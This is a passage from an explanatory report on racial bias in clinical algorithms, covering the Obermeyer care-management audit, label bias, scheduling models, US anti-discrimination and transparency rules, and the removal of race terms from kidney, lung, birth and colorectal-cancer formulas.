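Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. To estimate the share without the disparity, the researchers ran a simulation in which they swapped White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose to 46.5%.

This figure is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve, because the swaps relied on how ill each patient turned out to be, which a model can only estimate in advance.

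In a second experiment, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. All three excluded race and used the same training method, but each predicted a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

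| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients accounted for 12.1% of all spending, down from 16.5%, but their share of *avoidable* costs hardly changed. According to the evidence that the paper reviews, care management does not reduce spending overall and works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. A health system that wants to prevent these would lose very little by giving up the total-cost label.

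The best candidate for a place in the programme is the person whom extra care would help most, who is not always the sickest. None of the three labels measures that benefit exactly. Health systems assume that the sickest people would benefit most, and the audit relied on the same assumption.

### Doctors corrected little of the disparity

The algorithm did not determine the final enrolment decision for most patients, so doctors could have noticed that some people with moderate scores were very ill. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked people at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

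Black patients could have made up a much larger share of those enrolled. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions within each band of scores, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black. If it had ignored the original score and chosen the patients with the worst predicted health, the share would have been 29.2%.

Enrolment depended not only on doctors' judgement but also on which clinic a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on human review to correct a biased score, especially when the reviewers see the score first.

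### What the manufacturer did

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which the paper does not name. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The company and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to develop the idea further for a future version of the product.

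The national figures make it unlikely that the problem was limited to one hospital. They also show, in a test on existing data, that a fairly easy change could remove most of the disparity as measured by chronic conditions. The paper reports a plan to change the product, but no results for patients selected by a revised version.

### Shortcut or label bias?

The audit's findings closely match the definition of label bias, because cost understates need more for Black patients and the algorithm learned to reproduce the understatement. Race was not an input, so developers could not have fixed the disparity by removing race from the model. Changing the label removed most of the disparity even though the inputs stayed the same. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers should choose better labels and do not need special statistical methods to make predictions independent of race.

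The algorithm's behaviour could also arguably be called a shortcut. If it had seen only complete and accurate lists of patients' diagnoses, it would have given the same score to any two people with the same conditions, and Black patients would have cost less than their scores predicted. But their costs matched their scores, so something in the inputs must have carried information about who receives less care for the same illness.

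Past spending is an obvious candidate for a shortcut. Suppose two patients have the same four conditions, but care for one cost $12,000 last year, while care for the other, who struggled to get appointments, cost $10,000. A model that predicts the same amounts for next year may be right about both, but a health system that treats cost as a measure of need will rank the second patient lower. On this reading, past spending is a proxy for access to care, much as insurance status was in the diabetes example. Insurance type or gaps in the recorded diagnoses could have had a similar effect.

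The audit showed that a model can disadvantage Black patients without receiving race as an input. It did not establish which of the model's inputs mattered, or whether they contain enough information to infer a patient's race. Researchers can examine both questions with formal tests of a trained model.

As with the diabetes model, the published definitions of a shortcut do not determine whether past spending is one, because they take the label as given. Past spending looks like a shortcut only if we have already decided that the model should predict illness.

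A developer who treats the problem as a shortcut might delete past costs and insurance type, which would leave a less accurate model that still predicts cost. Treating it as label bias means changing the label, which is the outcome the model predicts, and keeping the inputs, since past spending may also help to predict illness. The experiments support changing the label, but they do not prove that deleting inputs would have failed, because the researchers did not report trying it.

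### A length-of-stay model in Chicago

A score can also misdirect help when its label is accurate, as with length of stay, which hospitals know almost exactly. Staff at the University of Chicago's hospital have described a model their data team built to predict which patients would go home soonest. The plan was to give those patients priority for case managers, who arrange services such as transport and home care, so that beds would become free sooner.

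Adding a patient's postcode made the predictions more accurate. But the postcodes associated with longer stays were in poorer neighbourhoods with mostly Black residents, so the plan would have directed extra help to richer and whiter patients. The team recognised the problem before the hospital used the model.

Suppose two patients recover equally quickly from the same operation. One goes home after three days, but the other stays for five because she lives alone on the third floor and nobody has arranged help for her at home. A model that uses postcode may predict stays like these correctly for years, but a case manager could shorten the second patient's stay by two days.

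The main problem was how the hospital planned to use the prediction. If case managers started with patients who were likely to stay longer than their medical condition required, the postcode could help direct support to people who needed it. Deleting the postcode would reduce the bias in the original plan, but it would also remove information that helps show who faces obstacles to going home.

### Missed appointments and double-booking

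Some clinics book two patients into the same slot to avoid losing time when patients miss appointments. They can use a model that predicts missed appointments to choose whom to double-book. Murray, Wachter and Cucina (2020) examined one such model, included with a widely used medical records system, in *Discrimination by Artificial Intelligence in a Commercial Electronic Health Record*. Besides past attendance, the model's inputs included personal characteristics such as ethnicity, religion and financial class, a category based on how the patient pays.

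To see which patients double-booking burdens most, suppose patients in one group miss 40% of their appointments and patients in another miss 20%. Two patients from the first group booked into the same slot will both turn up 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 64% (0.8 × 0.8) for two from the second group. The clinic will therefore have fewer clashes if it double-books only the first group.

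A patient from the first group who arrives on time has a 60% chance of finding another patient booked into the same slot, while a patient from the second group has no such risk. Patients who keep their appointments therefore wait because others with similar characteristics often miss theirs. If long waits discourage them from coming back, the next set of records will show an even higher rate of missed appointments for their group.

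Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, used data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than others. Combining a prediction model with a standard scheduling method made Black patients wait longer. The researchers then changed the method to also minimise the racial difference in waiting times, which removed the difference without significantly increasing the clinic's scheduling costs.

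Deleting ethnicity, religion and financial class from the model is a simpler remedy, and it would stop a clinic from treating two people with the same attendance record differently on those grounds. However, the model would still use past attendance, which also depends on whether people can get time off work or afford the journey. A clinic could avoid the problem altogether by offering patients with high scores reminders, transport or a video appointment instead of a worse slot.

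### Have the tools changed since 2019?

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that label biases "are fixable" and hoped that other manufacturers would follow the company they had worked with. There is little public evidence about what happened next. Most of these products remain proprietary, and a company can revise a model or leave it unchanged without publishing anything.

In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) argues that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect unfair results. Runquist also notes that the evidence is deepest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

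In a Medicare pilot called WISeR, companies use AI to help decide whether the programme should approve certain treatments in advance. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post about oversight of medical AI, summarises records of the pilot that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six companies for problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

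In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' reviews raised the figure to 84%. The clinicians therefore reversed about 58% of the AI's decisions to withhold approval (22 of every 38). Human review made far more difference here than in the care-management programme. But we cannot tell from the overall reversal rate whether the AI's errors fell more heavily on one racial group or on poorer patients. An audit like the one in 2019 would need outcomes for each group and a measure of who needed the treatment.

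The companies in the pilot earn part of their pay from the savings on denied requests. This gives buyers another reason to ask what a tool's maker is rewarded for, though it is a different problem from a biased label.

### What anti-discrimination law requires

In the United States, the main federal rule on unfair clinical algorithms comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains. These tools include AI and simpler clinical formulas, including those that explicitly use race. Hospitals and other covered organisations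 must also take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use such tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*.

The rule only partly covers the cases in this section. Type of insurance, income and postcode are not protected characteristics, so a tool that disadvantages Medicaid patients would break the rule only if the result also amounted to discrimination by race, disability or another protected characteristic. The rule covers tools used in clinical care, so a model that only schedules appointments may fall outside it, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply to the clinic.

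Hospitals could also miss racial bias by following the 2024 rule literally. The rule requires them to look for tools with inputs that measure a protected characteristic, but the care-management algorithm used age and sex, not race. A hospital might therefore have listed the algorithm and checked it only for bias by age and sex.

The provision on decision tools was still in force in June 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected sections, which do not include the one on decision tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule stands.

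A neighbouring area of law that bears directly on the Obermeyer case has narrowed. Lawyers distinguish intentional discrimination from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral policy harms one group more than another. An algorithm that excludes race and predicts cost for ordinary business reasons is clearly a neutral policy. Without evidence of intent to discriminate, a legal challenge to it would probably have to rest on disparate impact.

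Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. HHS's regulations under Title VI used to prohibit methods that had a discriminatory effect. On 23 July 2026, HHS announced that it had removed disparate-impact liability from the regulations, effective immediately. The department argued that these provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to make decisions by race to avoid investigation. It will still consider statistical disparities, but as evidence of whether someone discriminated on purpose.

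The Justice Department had made a similar change in December 2025, which Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* says rests on "a gross misrepresentation of the law". A 2001 Supreme Court decision stopped private individuals from bringing disparate-impact claims under Title VI. Now that the agencies no longer enforce the standard either, people with such a claim are "effectively without recourse under Title VI", according to *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* by LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people. LeadingAge adds that the change applies only to Title VI.

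Section 1557 is a separate law, but its ban on racial discrimination relies on Title VI, and courts have not settled whether it allows disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court could have addressed the question in *CVS Pharmacy v. Doe*, in which people with HIV objected to an insurance plan that made them get their medicines by post. It dismissed the case without deciding the issue, as CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, explains. So although a hospital has a duty to look for discrimination in its decision tools, it is uncertain whether an unintended racial disparity would put it in breach of the law.

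The new Title VI rule may also affect which fixes hospitals will try. LeadingAge reports that HHS removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A clinic might now hesitate to adopt a scheduling method that uses patients' race, even to equalise waiting times. Changing a model's label from cost to illness carries less of this risk, because the resulting model does not need patients' race as an input.

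### What transparency rules require

Separate rules cover what software companies must tell their customers. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a voluntary certification programme for medical records software. More than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

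According to Nonalgorithmic, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool since January 2025. These include who developed and paid for the tool, its purpose, its training data, its known risks, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also carry out risk management for these tools.

Such a label might have helped a hospital notice that a score for "need" actually predicted cost. It would not by itself have revealed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, because detecting this required medical records as well as scores. The requirement also applies only to tools that come with certified software, so a health system that bought a risk score separately and ran it on insurance claims might never have received the information.

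These requirements are about to end. ONC's original proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, was to drop 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and abolish the AI "model card", ONC's term for the information for users. The final rule, HTI-5, issued in October 2026, is milder overall. It cuts 14 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). But it still abolishes the model card, and Nonalgorithmic reports that it also ends the risk-management requirement.

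According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons for removing the model card were that clinicians rarely opened it while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that other rules already deal with the safety and fairness of algorithms. HHS expects the whole package to save $1.55 billion. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the card's main readers were the hospital committees that decide which tools to buy and check whether they work as promised, rather than clinicians at the bedside.

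The objection seems sound for the kind of bias in the Obermeyer audit. That kind of disparity appears only across thousands of patients, so a committee with access to all the scores can see it but a doctor treating one patient cannot. ONC's argument that other rules fill the gap is also weaker than it looks. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices. The only federal protection left for those tools will be the anti-discrimination rule, and it is unclear whether that rule applies to unintended disparities.

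The HTI-5 rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*). After that date, hospitals may have to make it a condition of purchase that they are told what a tool predicts and from which data. Runquist's article offers sample contract clauses for this and a checklist for examining a tool's fairness before buying it.

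## Does taking race out of a clinical formula make it fairer?

The care-management algorithm disadvantaged Black patients even though its developers left race out. Several older, simpler formulas include race openly, so the only question is whether using it is wrong. Since 2020, American medicine has been removing the race term from three of the best known, which estimate kidney function, normal lung function and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Removing it from the kidney formula has helped many Black patients get transplants, but has also made the formula somewhat less accurate by some measures. The new lung norms could disqualify some Black patients from a job or an operation.

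### The kidney formula

Healthy kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product of muscle, out of the blood. Measuring filtration directly is difficult, so laboratories estimate it from the creatinine left in the blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. A value of 90 or above is normal, and one below 15 means kidney failure. American doctors can generally refer a patient for a transplant when eGFR drops below 20 or dialysis begins, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026).

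The NYC Health Department's *Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Inaugural Report* (2022) sets out the equation that many laboratories used from 2009. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)<sup>−1.209</sup> × 0.993<sup>age</sup> × 1.159 if he is Black

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 has an eGFR of 18.6 without the race multiplier, which is low enough for a transplant referral. If his record lists him as Black, the multiplier raises his eGFR to 21.5, which is too high. He would have to wait until his creatinine reached about 3.8, whereas other men his age would qualify at about 3.4. An earlier equation used a larger multiplier, 1.21.

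The developers of that earlier equation, published in 1999, justified the term by writing that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Obayemi and colleagues call this a misconception without evidence. Black participants in the studies of the time did have higher creatinine, but the cause is still unclear. Part of it could be social, since diet and physical work both affect creatinine and vary with living conditions, but this has not been established. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes work by Hsu and colleagues in which the difference persisted after they accounted for several influences on creatinine other than kidney function.

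Whatever caused the average difference between groups, the multiplier applied it in full to every patient recorded as Black, and it gave no guidance for people of mixed background. It also delayed treatment for Black Americans, who are about four times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure, according to the National Kidney Foundation (2026).

### What the new kidney equation changed

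*Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts that in 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists, pharmacists, statisticians and others recommended that every US laboratory switch to a version of the equation refitted without race. The new equation gives the man in the example an eGFR of 19.7 whatever his race. This qualifies him for referral, whereas the old equation did so only if he was not Black. For a non-Black patient, the new estimate of kidney function is slightly higher than the old one.

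The new equation is a compromise between the two old values, so it tends to underestimate kidney function in Black people and overestimate it in everyone else. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney testing in diabetes, reports that both errors are slight. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Inker and colleagues, who developed the equation, found that it sorted patients into stages of kidney disease about as well as the old one, with a modest bias. Hsu and colleagues found that leaving race out of creatinine equations produced a larger bias and poorer accuracy. The federation of European laboratories still supports the 2009 equation but without the multiplier, which would give everyone in the example 18.6.

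Underestimating kidney function can also harm patients. The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so a patient whose eGFR is lower than their true kidney function may get too small a dose. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that pharmacy leaders at MultiCare, a health system in Washington State, at first resisted the new equation because they were concerned about dosing.

A better blood test would avoid most of this trade-off. Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also filter, and equations based on it are about equally accurate with or without race. The obstacle is cost. Before adding the test, Cook County Health in Chicago, where most patients are Black or Latino, had to consider that 20% to 30% of its patients pay for their own care.

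### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplant waiting lists, banned race-based eGFR in July 2022 (OPTN, 2025). But people already on the list had lost waiting time under the old formula, and waiting time helps decide who gets a kidney. From January 2023, OPTN therefore required every transplant centre to look for Black candidates whose eGFR would have reached 20 earlier without the race multiplier, and to apply to have their waiting time backdated.

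By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. The typical wait for a kidney from a deceased donor is three to five years. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) summarises a study by Khazanchi and colleagues that compared transplant rates before and after the policy. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began. It then fell gradually, but the rate for all other candidates fell equally fast, so the decline doesn't suggest that the policy's effect was fading.

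Transplants among other candidates did not fall significantly when the policy began. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of 1.8 per 1,000 listings to a rise of 0.7, so a small drop is possible. The study was not randomised, and another change in early 2023 might explain part of the rise among Black candidates. Still, it is hard to think of one that would have helped only Black candidates then.

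The correction missed many people. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that only 109 of 274 Black candidates flagged as possibly eligible got waiting time back. Some of the others had died, left the list or already had a transplant, but the largest group, 104 people, had no suitable laboratory result on file. To reclaim the time, a patient needed a record of a blood test from before dialysis, and the centre could not see tests from many emergency departments, local clinics and private laboratories. In this sample, those who got time back did not differ significantly from the rest in insurance type or neighbourhood deprivation.

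The policy also could not help anyone who never reached the transplant waiting list. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund argues that the gains levelled off because the policy made up for a past harm, and that getting onto the list is now the main obstacle.

### How a lung norm can hide damage

In spirometry, a patient blows into a machine as hard as possible. One common measure is the volume of air blown out in the first second. Doctors compare it with the volume expected of a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height, and usually treat 80% or more of the expected value as normal.

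For decades, the expected value also depended on race. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* explains that older equations multiplied it by 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, replaced these factors with separate equations for each racial group, but the expected values for Black Americans were still 10–15% lower.

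Suppose a man blows out 2.9 litres and the expected value for a White man like him is 4.0. That is 72.5% of expected, which counts as impaired. If he is Black and the laboratory uses the old race factor, the expected value falls to 3.52 litres, which puts him at 82%, and his lungs count as normal.

The race term was supposed to capture an inborn difference. Ancestry does contribute to differences in lung function, according to *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024*, but recorded race is a poor substitute for it and the environment also matters. The problem is how researchers chose the "healthy" people for the norms. They excluded smokers and people with known lung disease, but could not exclude everyone who had grown up beside a busy road or worked in dust and had lost some lung function without being diagnosed.

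Suppose the residents of two towns are born with the same lungs, but heavy traffic and a foundry reduce lung function in the second town by 12%. A typical resident there blows out 3.52 litres, compared with 4.0 in the first town. If researchers set a separate norm for each town by testing people who feel well, the typical resident of the second town will score 100%, because the norm already includes the damage. A resident of that town who later falls ill and drops to 2.92 litres will score 83% and pass as healthy, even though his lung function is 27% lower than if he had stayed well and breathed cleaner air.

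The separate norm would also look like a statistical improvement, because it would fit healthy-seeming people in the second town better than a shared norm. As with the diabetes labels, testing on data with the same fault cannot reveal the problem.

Racial differences in lung function probably have both biological and environmental or social causes, in unknown proportions. For a 2025 article, Khazanchi and colleagues reviewed the studies that led to race-based norms. Many of these studies emphasised biological explanations and ignored known environmental and social ones, according to Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function*. Such studies cannot show how much of the 10–15% difference is due to lung damage.

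Following patients over time gives a more direct test. If the old norms hid disease, Black patients whom only the new norms classify as abnormal should get worse as sick people do. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* found that these patients' lung function followed a course similar to that of Black patients who were abnormal under both norms. White patients whom the new norms moved from abnormal to normal resembled White patients who were normal under both. This supports the change, although the data came from a single centre, and people referred for lung tests may differ from the general public.

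### Who gains and who loses from a race-neutral norm

The American Thoracic Society recommended in 2023 that laboratories stop using race-specific norms for lung function. The replacement is called race-neutral, but it is a weighted average of the old race-specific equations. If the old norm for Black patients reflected lung damage, some of that effect remains in the average.

Suppose the averaged norm for the man in the example is 3.75 litres. His 2.9 litres is now 77% of normal, so if he is Black he moves from normal to impaired. A White man who blows out 3.1 litres moves from impaired to normal, as his result rises from 77.5% to 83%. His earlier result may have been a false alarm, or the new norm may miss early disease.

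In clinic data from *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, race-neutral equations raised the severity grade of 22.8% of Black patients and lowered that of 19.3% of White patients. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports a similar pattern at a hospital laboratory serving many poor patients, where Hispanic patients were also more likely to get a normal result. Technicians there sometimes guessed the race they recorded, which could have affected the norm used to interpret a patient's test.

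Projections from a national health survey suggest that switching norms would change whether or how 12.5 million Americans are classified as having impaired breathing. The table shows the expected net changes for Black and White Americans.

| Result of the switch | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung function without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
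| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe impairment rating for work | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Lungs too weak to qualify as a firefighter | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Disability pay for military veterans | $1.10 billion more a year | $0.52 billion less a year |

The firefighting figures cover working-age adults exposed to dust or fumes, few of whom want to be firefighters, so they overstate the number of careers at stake. But they show that a lower score can both help and harm the same person. A Black veteran with damaged lungs may get compensation he would not have received under the old norm, and then fail the medical for a new job. Similarly, surgeons in one experiment who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from Black patients, which could spare some patients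 a dangerous operation and deny others a cure.

The two norms predict breathing symptoms, hospital stays and deaths about equally well, with AUCs that differ by about one percentage point or less, so prediction accuracy does not show which is better. But AUC averages over every possible threshold, and doctors use only one or two. At the usual threshold, the new norm flags more of the Black patients who will become ill, but also more of those who will not. Among White and Hispanic patients, it flags fewer of both.

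For compensation, a race-specific norm seems clearly wrong if it includes the effects of pollution or dusty work, since the payment is meant to cover that damage. For a job or an operation, the person needs to be able to breathe well enough for it. Measuring the volume of air in litres, or using an exercise test, may be a better way to assess that than a percentage of any group's norm.

### The birth calculator

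A woman who has had a caesarean can usually choose between planning another one and attempting labour. In 2007 a research network funded by the US National Institutes of Health published a calculator that estimates her chance of a vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) if she attempts labour. According to *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms*, the calculator's inputs include age, body mass index, previous births and whether she is Black or Hispanic.

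The calculator gives odds of about 3 to 1, or a 75% chance, of a vaginal birth to a woman of 30 with a body mass index of 25, no earlier vaginal birth, and a first caesarean for a reason unlikely to recur. The term for Black women roughly halves those odds to 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance, and the term for Hispanic women has almost the same effect. A clinic that encourages labour only above 70% would change its advice because of the race term alone.

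The developers found that Black and Hispanic women in their data had fewer successful attempts. But an attempt "fails" when a doctor decides to operate, so the outcome depends partly on the hospital and its staff. If staff gave up on labour sooner with Black women, the calculator would give later Black patients a lower chance of success, which could discourage them from trying. The original data also linked success to insurance type and marital status, which the developers left out of the formula. Private insurance doesn't change the body's ability to give birth, so the insurance link is a good reason to suspect that care or living conditions explain some of the racial link too.

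For *Automating Racism*, researchers interviewed 17 obstetricians and midwives and 31 patients at four sites in 2019 and 2020, and recorded 14 appointments. Clinicians who kept to strict cut-offs steered low-scoring Black and Hispanic women towards another caesarean. Some did not explain how the calculator worked, so patients who wanted a vaginal birth had to find out for themselves that race had lowered their score. The study can show how clinicians steered patients, but it is too small to establish how often they did so.

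Steering Black and Latina women towards repeat caesareans may have led to worse outcomes. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that among these women, severe complications were more common after planned repeat caesareans than after vaginal births, while the rates were similar among White women. However, the vaginal births included only successful attempts at labour. An attempt can also end in an unplanned caesarean, after which Black women had the highest estimated rate of severe complications of any group. The comparison therefore does not prove that attempting labour is safer than planning a repeat caesarean.

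A revised calculator, released in 2021, drops race and ethnicity and adds treatment for long-standing high blood pressure. Its AUC is about 0.75, the same as the original's, so removing race reduced overall accuracy little, if at all. High blood pressure is more common in Black women, so the new input may preserve some of the old racial difference in scores, but it lowers scores only for women treated for the condition.

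The original formula can also work when neither its Black nor its Hispanic deduction applies. *Prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery in Chinese parturients* tested it on 444 women in Nanjing and reported an AUC of 0.83.

It is hard to tell whether the new calculator has changed how women give birth, because vaginal birth after a caesarean was already becoming more common in the United States. The rate rose from 10.7% in 2010 to 16.2% in 2020, according to *Racial, Ethnic, and Geographic Differences in Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* (Chehab, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024), so a later rise would not by itself show that the calculator was responsible.

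### How far the change had spread by 2026

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. By October 2024, a coalition of health systems around Philadelphia had removed race from the three formulas above and from guidelines for anaemia in pregnancy, according to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024).

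Adoption of race-free equations is furthest along for kidney function, helped by OPTN's ban, but McGovern describes it as uneven even there. Some bedside analysers still run older equations that staff cannot easily update. For drug dosing, many pharmacists use Cockcroft-Gault, a formula from the 1970s. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation and several pharmacy organisations called for the 2021 equation to replace it. Cockcroft-Gault has no race term, but its developers based it on data from 249 men, all of them White.

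Lung testing has changed more slowly. According to DiMe, a professional society for digital medicine, five of the eight institutions in New York City's coalition that had chosen to work on lung tests were still planning the change in 2024. Most US states use the American Medical Association's guides to assess injured workers, and at the time of the 2025 article the current edition still recommended race-based norms. The association has accepted a change for the next edition.

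When the New York institutions looked into the VBAC calculator, they found that their staff hardly used it. Race often influenced how clinicians advised women anyway. In such a clinic, replacing the calculator would do very little unless clinicians also changed how they advised women.

The California Health Care Foundation (CHCF) says progress has been slow because clinicians, software vendors, specialist societies and insurers each control part of a tool, so none of them can easily replace it alone.

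### The case against race terms

Much of this activity followed an article by Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), *Hidden in plain sight: reconsidering the use of race correction in clinical algorithms*. They collected race terms from across medicine and argued that many of them direct attention or treatment away from groups that already receive less care. They suggested that developers ask whether the evidence for a race term is sound, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains it, and whether using it would reduce or deepen inequality.

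The kidney multiplier does badly on the last two questions. Muscle mass was a weak explanation for the multiplier, which delayed transplants for people who were already more likely to need them. The VBAC term rested on a correlation with no established mechanism, and its predictions could be self-fulfilling.

The argument for removing race is strongest for lung function. A spirometry norm defines healthy lung function, so a norm taken from people with poorer living conditions will treat the effects of those conditions as healthy. Describing each group more accurately does not justify race-specific norms, because the harm comes from using that description as the standard of health.

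The argument is weaker as a case against race terms in general. Whether a race term deepens inequality depends on the decision the formula is used for, as the examples of the firefighter and the veteran show, and one formula is often used for several decisions.

### When a race term corrects for poor records

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) describes a case where removing race from a formula would probably hurt Black patients. People with a close relative who has had colorectal cancer are at higher risk themselves, so doctors use family history to decide whom to screen early. But clinicians ask some patients about it less carefully than others, and some patients don't know what their relatives died of. A blank family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk in some groups than in others, and a formula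 that ignores race treats all blanks the same.

Zink and colleagues used data on 77,836 adults in the American South, most of whom had joined the study through community health centres. Black participants reported a family history less often than White participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often said they did not know, yet a slightly higher share of them developed the cancer over the next ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). The researchers then built two risk models with the same medical and lifestyle inputs, one that ignored race and one that included it and let family history count differently for Black and White participants.

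In the race-blind model, a known family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 for everyone. The second model estimated this ratio at 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants, so a known history barely changed its estimate of a Black participant's risk. Among people with no known history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants.

Adding race barely improved AUC, from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants, but it improved calibration more. The race-blind model underestimated cancer risk in Black participants and overestimated it in White participants, and the race term reduced both errors. If a health system offered screening to the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, Black participants would make up 74.4% of those selected with the race term and 66.1% without it. Here the race term directs care towards Black patients, the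 opposite of what Vyas and colleagues feared. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* raises a similar concern about omitting race when predicting recurrence.

The result is a sound reason to keep race in this model, but missing family histories explain less of it than the paper's title implies. Suppose 8.4 in every 100 Black participants really had a family history, the same rate White participants reported, and the records missed 2.5 of them. Those people would be a small share of everyone recorded as having no history, and would raise that group's average risk by only about 2%. The ratio for family history would fall from 1.80 to about 1.76, still far above 1.02.

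Another cause must be involved, possibly false reports, such as a relative's stomach cancer remembered as bowel cancer, which would weaken the link much faster than missing reports. Chance may also play a part, since the plausible range for the ratio among Black participants runs from 0.75 to 1.34. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting could contribute, and that the higher risk among Black participants without a known family history probably also reflects unequal screening, access to care and environment. Their results were similar after they accounted for income, education and insurance, and after they changed how they coded family history.

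The argument therefore applies only when the model predicts an outcome that the records capture about equally well in each group, and when a high score brings help. Colorectal cancer comes close, because cancer registries and death records include cases that a clinic might miss. The argument would fail for a model trained on diabetes diagnoses or healthcare costs, where a race term could simply help the model predict who gets less care. Zink and colleagues list biased labels as one situation in which a race adjustment may not improve predictions.

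Even where a race term is justified, it disadvantages some of the people it is meant to help. Compared with a White person with no known family history of colorectal cancer, a White person with one has 1.80 times the predicted odds, while a Black person has about 1.4 times the odds with or without one. If a Black woman is certain that her mother had the disease, this barely changes her score, because other people's histories were unreliable. If clinicians asked every patient carefully about their relatives and recorded how sure the patient was, a model could give her answer its proper weight.

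## Is a patient's neighbourhood a risk factor or a shortcut?

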